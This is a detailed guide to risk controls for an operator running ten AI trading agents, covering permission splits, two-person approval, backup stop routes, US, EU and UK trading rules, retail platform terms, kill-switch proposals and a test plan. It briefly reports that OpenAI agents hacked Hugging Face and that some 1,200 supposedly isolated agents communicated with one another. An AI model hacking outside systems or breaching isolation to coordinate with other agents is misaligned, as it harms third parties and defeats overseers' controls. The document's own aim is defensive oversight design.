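The AI agent aixbt publishes commentary on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025 it lost 55 ether, worth about $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports the maintainer's account that an intruder gained access to the agent's dashboard, and treats a scam as another possible explanation. The team paused the dashboard and moved to new keys after the loss.

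The money came from what the maintainer called the "simulation wallet". A wallet for simulations does not need to hold $100,000 in real money, and a small balance would have limited the loss no matter who controlled the dashboard.

The dashboard evidently let its user trigger a payment. Staff use a control centre's dashboard all day, often on several computers, so its login is among the easiest to expose. If the dashboard only displayed information, an intruder would see the operator's positions but could not move money or change a limit.

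### Separate permissions for staff

The operator can divide the control centre's powers among several logins, so that stealing one gives an intruder only part of them.

| Login | What it allows | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Read positions, orders and alarms | Learn what the agents hold |
| Duty staff | View, and halt any agent | Keep the agents halted |
| Risk officer | View, halt, flatten, and propose or approve a higher limit | Force sales at bad prices, but not raise a limit alone |
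| Engineer | Prepare changes to the software | Nothing in live trading until a second person approves the change |

Withdrawals stay under a separate login. According to Crypto Valley Journal, a report by the crypto exchange Bitget and the security firm SlowMist similarly recommends that the software have separate permissions for analysis, trading and access to funds.

These permissions fail if an intruder controls the control centre's software, because that software checks them. Each local gateway therefore needs its own maximum that the centre cannot raise. If the control centre sent the gateway beside exchange A a limit of $10 million of bitcoin, the gateway would still reject anything above $150,000. Two people would have to approve any change to that maximum directly on the gateway, using logins that the control centre does not manage.

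Operators also have to check that the barriers between agents work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. An operator should try to send messages between its own agents, and from each agent to the limit settings, and confirm that every attempt fails.

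### Two people to loosen a limit, one to stop

Raising a limit can wait for a second person's approval, but stopping the agents often can't. Suppose three people are on duty, and each has a 90 per cent chance of responding within a minute. If any one of them can stop the agents, the stop will come too late about one time in 1,000. If two have to agree, it will come too late about one time in 36.

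Requiring a second approval to raise a limit protects against a stolen login. Suppose each of two logins has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that both are stolen in the same year is 0.04 per cent. If the thefts have a correlation of 0.3, the chance rises to about 0.63 per cent. Two approvers who recover their passwords through the same email service, or who approve requests on the same computer, give much less protection than two with independent logins would.

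The same rule should cover every action that loosens a control, including restarting a halted agent, lengthening the time before a permission expires and switching off an alarm. One person alone can halt an agent, shorten that time or switch an alarm on.

### A stop route outside the main system

During its November outage, Cloudflare found that some of its emergency tools depended on the systems that had failed. The customer login page used Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots. That test was down, so customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings unless they had a separate access code for programs. Security checks also kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

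When a Cloudflare problem disrupted Zerodha for 16 minutes in December 2025, customers could still close positions through WhatsApp, using a backup that runs independently of the broker's main system. Only a few thousand people tried it that day, according to *Today’s Cloudflare Issue and a reminder about Kite WhatsApp Backup*, a notice that quotes the company's Nithin Kamath. Some customers had no reason to trade during the disruption, but the notice's stated purpose was to make more people aware of the backup.

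For the operator with ten agents, the second route could be a small program on a server at a different cloud company, which staff would reach over a mobile network. It would send a stop command straight to the central and local gateways. Staff would log in with a physical security key, so they would not need email or the usual login service. If both routes failed, staff could phone the venues using a printed list of emergency phone numbers and account numbers.

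An intruder could also use an emergency login that skips the normal checks, so the login should allow its user to halt agents and cancel their orders, but not to restart agents, flatten positions or change limits. An intruder could still cancel one side of a hedge, so every use of the login should alert everyone on duty. With these safeguards, the operator can give the login to all staff who might be alone on a night shift.

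## What regulators require and how to test the controls

Brokers and trading firms in the US, the EU and the UK must by law have several of the controls described so far and review them at least once a year. Private customers don't have to build an order gateway or a kill switch. Regulators wrote the main rules for firms between 2010 and 2016, before language models could trade, but the duties are the same for any kind of trading program.

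### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies to brokers and dealers that can trade securities directly on an exchange or similar trading system, or that let customers do so under the broker's own identification code. It does not apply to someone who only has an account with a broker. A retail broker that only forwards orders to another firm may also fall outside the rule, in which case the duty lies with the firm that sends the orders to the exchange.

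Under the rule, a broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, both for each customer in total and for the firm as a whole, and reject any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The rule contains no dollar amounts and requires only that the limits be "appropriate". Merrill Lynch's limits were far too high to meet that standard.

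Suppose agents 1 to 4 trade shares in four accounts of $100,000 at a broker with direct access to an exchange. The broker has to limit the customer's total across the four accounts. It needs finer limits, such as one for a single share or sector, only where appropriate, and it doesn't have to count futures or bitcoin the customer holds elsewhere. The limit exists to protect the broker. If agent 3 spent its whole $100,000 on one worthless company, the customer would bear the whole loss.

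The broker must keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control". The operator therefore cannot set or raise them, and the broker must run its own checks even if the operator has an excellent gateway. As a narrow exception, a broker can assign checks on regulatory matters, such as whether a customer may trade a certain share, by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows more about the person behind the order. The first broker remains responsible for the result. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff added that this customer must not be trading for its own account, and confirmed that brokers may use risk software from independent suppliers.

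The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification. The rule itself does not prescribe a particular test or mention a kill switch.

### The EU regulation on algorithmic trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016) is more specific. It binds investment firms (businesses authorised to trade or provide investment services) that use algorithms to trade.

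| Subject | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Release of an algorithm | Set limits on its products, orders, positions and venues, and have a person chosen by senior management approve it |
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders with an unusual price, value or volume, cap the number of messages, and count every order towards the limits immediately |
| Kill functionality | Be able to cancel any or all open orders at any or all venues at once, and know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order |
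| Real-time monitoring | Have both the responsible trader and an independent risk function watch all algorithmic trading, with alerts within five seconds |
| Yearly self-assessment | Review all algorithms and controls, write a validation report, and correct the faults it identifies |

The kill functionality requirement covers only open orders. Cancelling agent 5's $20,000 order would satisfy it even if the agent still held $100,000 of stock-index futures. Elsewhere, the regulation requires a plan for managing positions after a shutdown and a way to shut down without disrupting the market, but it does not require the firm to close its positions.

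To stop programs stuck in a loop, another provision requires the system to switch off after a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. The employee who repeatedly lifted Goldman's blocks would not have met this standard.

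Firms remain fully responsible for software they buy from others, and they must review any material change to live trading before it happens. If a firm rents a language model and the supplier replaces the one behind agents 3, 4, 8 and 10 overnight, the firm cannot review the change beforehand. It should either require the supplier by contract to keep the version fixed or halt those agents whenever the version changes. The firm also has to test that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", which is much harder to establish for a program that reads news than for one that reads prices.

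The regulation exempts a program from the testing duties if it only proposes trades and a person carries them out without automation. A firm whose staff entered each of agent 3's suggested trades by hand could rely on this exemption, but it would be exposed to all the weaknesses of human approval.

### The UK and the FCA's review

The UK kept this regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, alongside provisions in the FCA's Handbook, as Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* explains. UK firms usually call it RTS 6. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) reported on how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were complying.

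All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. At many, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's internal gateway. Most of the weaknesses concerned the people and documents around the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a limit, and some compliance staff did not understand how the limits worked. A few self-assessments skipped whole subjects, including outsourcing.

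Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on those suppliers' simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the algorithms had been developed. Almost all operators of language-model agents are in that position because they cannot inspect how the supplier trained the model.

The FCA based its review on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It does not describe sending any test orders itself, so its favourable finding on pre-trade controls is weaker evidence than a record of the controls refusing such orders would be. It required two firms to provide attestations (formal statements about their compliance), according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review created no new rules.

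Many of the firms in the review followed the good practice of keeping an inventory that listed each algorithm's purpose, owner, permitted users and markets, and in some cases its limits. An inventory for ten agents fits on one page, with a column added for the model version.

### A trading firm, a broker and a customer with ten agents

The same ten agents create different duties depending on who runs them.

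| Who runs or carries the agents | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| A trading firm | Bound by the market access rule if it is a broker or dealer with direct access; otherwise its broker is | Bound by the whole regulation if it is an investment firm that trades by algorithm |
| A broker | Must check the orders of every customer it gives direct access | Must apply its own separate limits and monitoring to clients who trade under its code |
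| A private customer of a retail broker | Not bound by the market access rule | Normally not an investment firm, so not bound by the regulation |

A private customer still has to obey market manipulation law and the venue's rules. Someone who uses agents to trade other people's money may also need to register as an adviser or broker.

The rules also differ by product. In the US, the market access rule covers the shares that agents 1 to 4 trade. Agents 5 and 6 trade futures, which come under the CFTC and the exchange, and agents 7 to 10 trade bitcoin, which is outside both the market access rule and the EU regulation. An EU investment firm must be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time. But if a private customer runs the agents, neither the rule nor the regulation requires anyone to add up the agents' total exposure across the four venues.

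### Who bears the losses under the 2026 retail terms

The companies that admit agents put the risk of a bad trade on the customer. Finder's comparison of their terms, published by Boston 25 News, covers five of them:

| Company | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk from trades the agent makes |
| Public | Sole responsibility for judging whether a strategy is suitable and for checking the instructions before activation |
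| SoFi, through a service called Composer | The final decision on every trade, and the risk of any departure from the strategy's logic |
| Coinbase | Full responsibility for their trading activity |
| Webull | Sole responsibility for checking orders and watching positions, with no liability on Webull for losses from AI-directed decisions |

Coinbase also offers Coinbase Advisor, a separate product that has registered as an investment adviser and requires approval before it acts. Its terms leave responsibility with the customer too.

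Account insurance does not cover trading losses, though customers may assume it does. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, when a US brokerage fails and assets are missing. Agents 1 to 4 hold $220,000 of shares and $180,000 of cash, so SIPC's limits would cover all of it if the broker failed and the assets were missing. If agent 3 acted on a fake headline and its $40,000 of shares fell to $10,000 as a result, SIPC would pay nothing.

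It is less clear who pays when the platform contributes to the loss. Suppose an agent places a $50,000 order and the platform lets it through, although the customer had set a $5,000 cap. The agent made the mistake, but the platform's control failed to stop it. The customer should be able to prove what the cap was at the time, which is one reason to save a dated copy of the settings after every change.

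### Proposals and unanswered questions in 2026

Much of this is unsettled, as the House Democrats' letter of 23 June to SEC chairman Paul Atkins shows. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC had approved any launch of agent trading, and whether it required safeguards such as position limits, order-size limits and transaction logs. They also asked whether a broker's duties are reduced when a customer uses an outside agent, when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

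*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading*, a post on a personal blog (elmerdata.ai, 2026), reported no public reply as of 13 August. Finder's comparison does not mention one either. Senator Mark Warner had already written to the Treasury on 2 June, asking it to bring interested parties together to clarify how financial firms may use AI agents. He said uncertainty was holding back innovation and putting customers at risk (Warner, 2026).

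The Bank of England's idea of a market-wide kill switch is at an earlier stage. On 30 June, Breeden listed it as one of several safeguards that the Bank's simulation work could explore, along with building public policy aims into the agents' objectives. She announced no rule and no date. Pressure to act comes partly from Parliament. In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the FCA, and both agreed in April to take steps, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

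A switch that stopped only AI agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents. Robinhood's separate agent accounts would make those orders fairly easy to identify at one broker, but a customer elsewhere can connect a program to an ordinary account, where its orders may look like anyone else's. A switch that stopped all trading would avoid this problem, but it would also stop people from buying when prices had fallen too far.

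Despite its similar name, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, has a different target. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu and Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

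According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or stop a system after certain incidents, including unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A trading accident as costly as Knight's would pass the $100 million threshold if a covered system caused it. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). IT Brew reported in the autumn that a Senate bill announced in September also proposed an "emergency button".

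An operator with ten agents would have no duties under the House bill but could still be affected by it. If the government suspended the model behind agents 3, 4, 8 and 10, all four would stop deciding at once while their positions stayed open. The bill could also require the developer to move dependent services to an earlier version of the model. The agents might then keep running on a version the operator had never tested.

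### The arguments over new rules

Supporters of new rules first ask who is responsible. Foster and Sherman point out that AI developers have operated largely outside securities regulation even though their systems make or enable investment decisions. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the law to settle who is liable before these systems become entrenched. It also criticises US banking regulators' revised guidance on managing model risk, issued in April 2026, which covers banks' familiar statistical models but leaves out generative and agentic AI, the models banks understand least. The regulators called the technology "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised a separate request for information.

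The SEC's leadership prefers to apply its existing rules. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, Chairman Atkins rejected an entirely new regime for AI and said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. But he also listed possible rulemaking on how the definition of a broker applies to trading software, which could affect companies that connect agents to markets. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, cites as a precedent the SEC's decision in the 1990s to let new electronic trading systems register as brokers instead of as full exchanges. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, reported that in October the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance that might be "too limited and too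 late".

Critics of the kill switch bill doubt that it would work in an emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that a mandate could also create a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the minimum and stop there. Trading controls carry the same risk, because a firm could have every limit that Rule 15c3-5 requires and set them as loosely as Merrill did.

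There is a strong case for relying on existing rules for a broker's checks on single orders. A broker has to refuse an oversized order whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose it. FIA says its recommended controls apply to AI as well as older technology. Even Better Markets says existing law can achieve a lot if regulators enforce it.

The existing rules are much weaker on matters that no single broker controls. They don't define what a model's developer owes an investor, address the risk of thousands of customers' agents selling on the same headline, or require retail platforms to offer a loss limit. New rules on those points would fill gaps, whereas a second set of order-size rules would mostly repeat what brokers already have to do.

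### A test plan for the ten agents

An operator can use the five tests below to find out whether its own controls work, which it cannot learn from the material above. Each test has a result that somebody can check afterwards. The pass marks and intervals are suggestions for the ten-agent example, and a larger or faster operator would need stricter ones.

| Test | Pass mark | Evidence to keep | How often |
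|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized order | The gateway refuses the order and the venue never receives it | The refusal with its time, reason and limit, and the venue's order list | Daily, and after every change to the gateway |
| Simultaneous orders at the shared limit | Exposure stays within the limit in all 1,000 runs, and exactly one order passes in each | The sequence of checks and reservations in each run | Monthly, and after every change to the gateway |
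| Lost venue | Purchases stop and open buy orders are gone within 65 seconds, and staff confirm positions by another route within five minutes | The venue's cancellation times, the alarm log and a screenshot of the positions | Quarterly, with a different venue each time |
| Stop during heavy trading | No agent's order leaves after the block, and every venue returns an empty list within three seconds | The gateway's log, each venue's order and fill records, and the time of the command | Quarterly, and once a year with small live orders |
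| Absent supervisor | The gateway halts the agent at its loss limit, and a second person responds within five minutes | The halt record, the times of all alarms and replies, and any requests that expired | Quarterly, without warning, including one public holiday |

A small test program should send the orders, using the same type of internal password as an agent. If staff instead asked agent 3 to place an absurd order, the model might refuse, and staff would not learn whether the gateway would have blocked it.

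Staff should also check that each test can fail. For example, they can switch off the order-size limit in a separate copy of the gateway and run the first test there. If the test still passes, it is broken. Whenever a real control fails a test, the agents that depend on it should stay halted until it passes again.

### Setting up each test

For the oversized order, the test program uses a practice account to send a $60,000 order from agent 3, whose limit is $10,000. It then sends a $6,000 order and tries to raise it to $60,000, and finally orders a product with no limit set. The gateway should accept the $6,000 order and refuse the other three requests.

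A $60,000 test order is too dangerous to send to a live venue, because it would trade if the control failed. Staff can instead lower agent 3's limit to $50 and send a live order for $100. This tests the same connection, and if the control fails, the operator makes at most a $100 purchase. Two people then have to approve the return to $10,000, and the record should show that they restored the right figure.

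The test of simultaneous orders runs on a copy of the gateway with a shared limit of $1,000,000, of which $900,000 is in use. Ten test programs each request $80,000 at the same moment, and the gateway should approve only one. A single successful run proves little, because a fault that lets more than one request through depends on timing. If the fault appeared in one run out of 100, a test of 300 runs would miss it about one time in 20, and 1,000 runs would almost never miss it. Adding random delays of a few milliseconds makes the fault more likely to appear.

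To simulate a lost venue, staff block the network between the control centre and crypto exchange B, where agents 9 and 10 have small live orders. The local gateway's permission expires after 60 seconds, which leaves five seconds for the cancellations. Meanwhile, the central gateway should count exchange B's full $150,000 cap against the shared limit. In a second version, staff leave the connection working but withhold the fill reports. This failure is harder to detect, and a gap in the fill numbers should trigger the alarm.

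To test the stop during heavy trading, staff replay the busiest minute of the past six months at twice its volume on practice accounts, then press the stop button. A common fault is that the stop command waits behind ordinary orders. If 2,000 messages were waiting and the gateway handled 500 a second, the command would take effect four seconds late. Fills already on their way do not count as a failure, as long as the gateway records them. While the block is in place, staff should also send one small hedge to confirm that they can still place hedges.

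Testing for an absent supervisor needs the least equipment. The person on duty agrees in advance to ignore every alarm during a ten-minute period whose timing only the organiser knows. During that period, a test program loses $25 a second on a practice account. The gateway should halt the program when losses reach $2,000, after 80 seconds, and send the alarm to a second person if the first hasn't answered within a minute. Unanswered approval requests should expire, and nothing should restart automatically. An operator who works alone can set the gateway to block purchases after 24 hours without a login, and test this by not logging in.

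### Which tests the rules require

The legal texts require some of these tests outright, and for others only the control itself.

| Test | US broker under the market access rule | EU or UK investment firm | Private customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized order | Control and yearly review required, test method left to the broker | Control and yearly stress test required | Good practice |
| Simultaneous orders | Total limit and yearly review required, this test is good practice | Control and yearly stress test required, the race between ten orders is good practice | Good practice |
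| Lost venue | Good practice | Yearly test of continuity arrangements required | Good practice |
| Stop during heavy trading | Good practice | Yearly test at twice the busiest volume required | Good practice |
| Absent supervisor | Good practice | Periodic test of emergency contacts required, the unannounced absence is good practice | Good practice |

The EU stress test must cover the kill functionality as well as the pre-trade limits, without affecting live trading. A firm should therefore run the doubled volume on a separate system and keep the yearly live drill small. Its risk function writes the results into the validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check the report, and senior management approves it. Each yearly review should begin by checking the current text of the rule, because lawmakers may have amended it since the last one.

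A customer who has connected agents to Robinhood or Coinbase without a gateway can still run a reduced version in an afternoon. At Coinbase, the customer can set the cap per trade to the lowest amount allowed and have the agent try to exceed it. At Robinhood, the customer can have the agent place a buy order worth a few dollars at a price far below the market, disconnect the agent, and check whether the order is still open. If it is, the customer will need to cancel open orders manually after disconnecting an agent.
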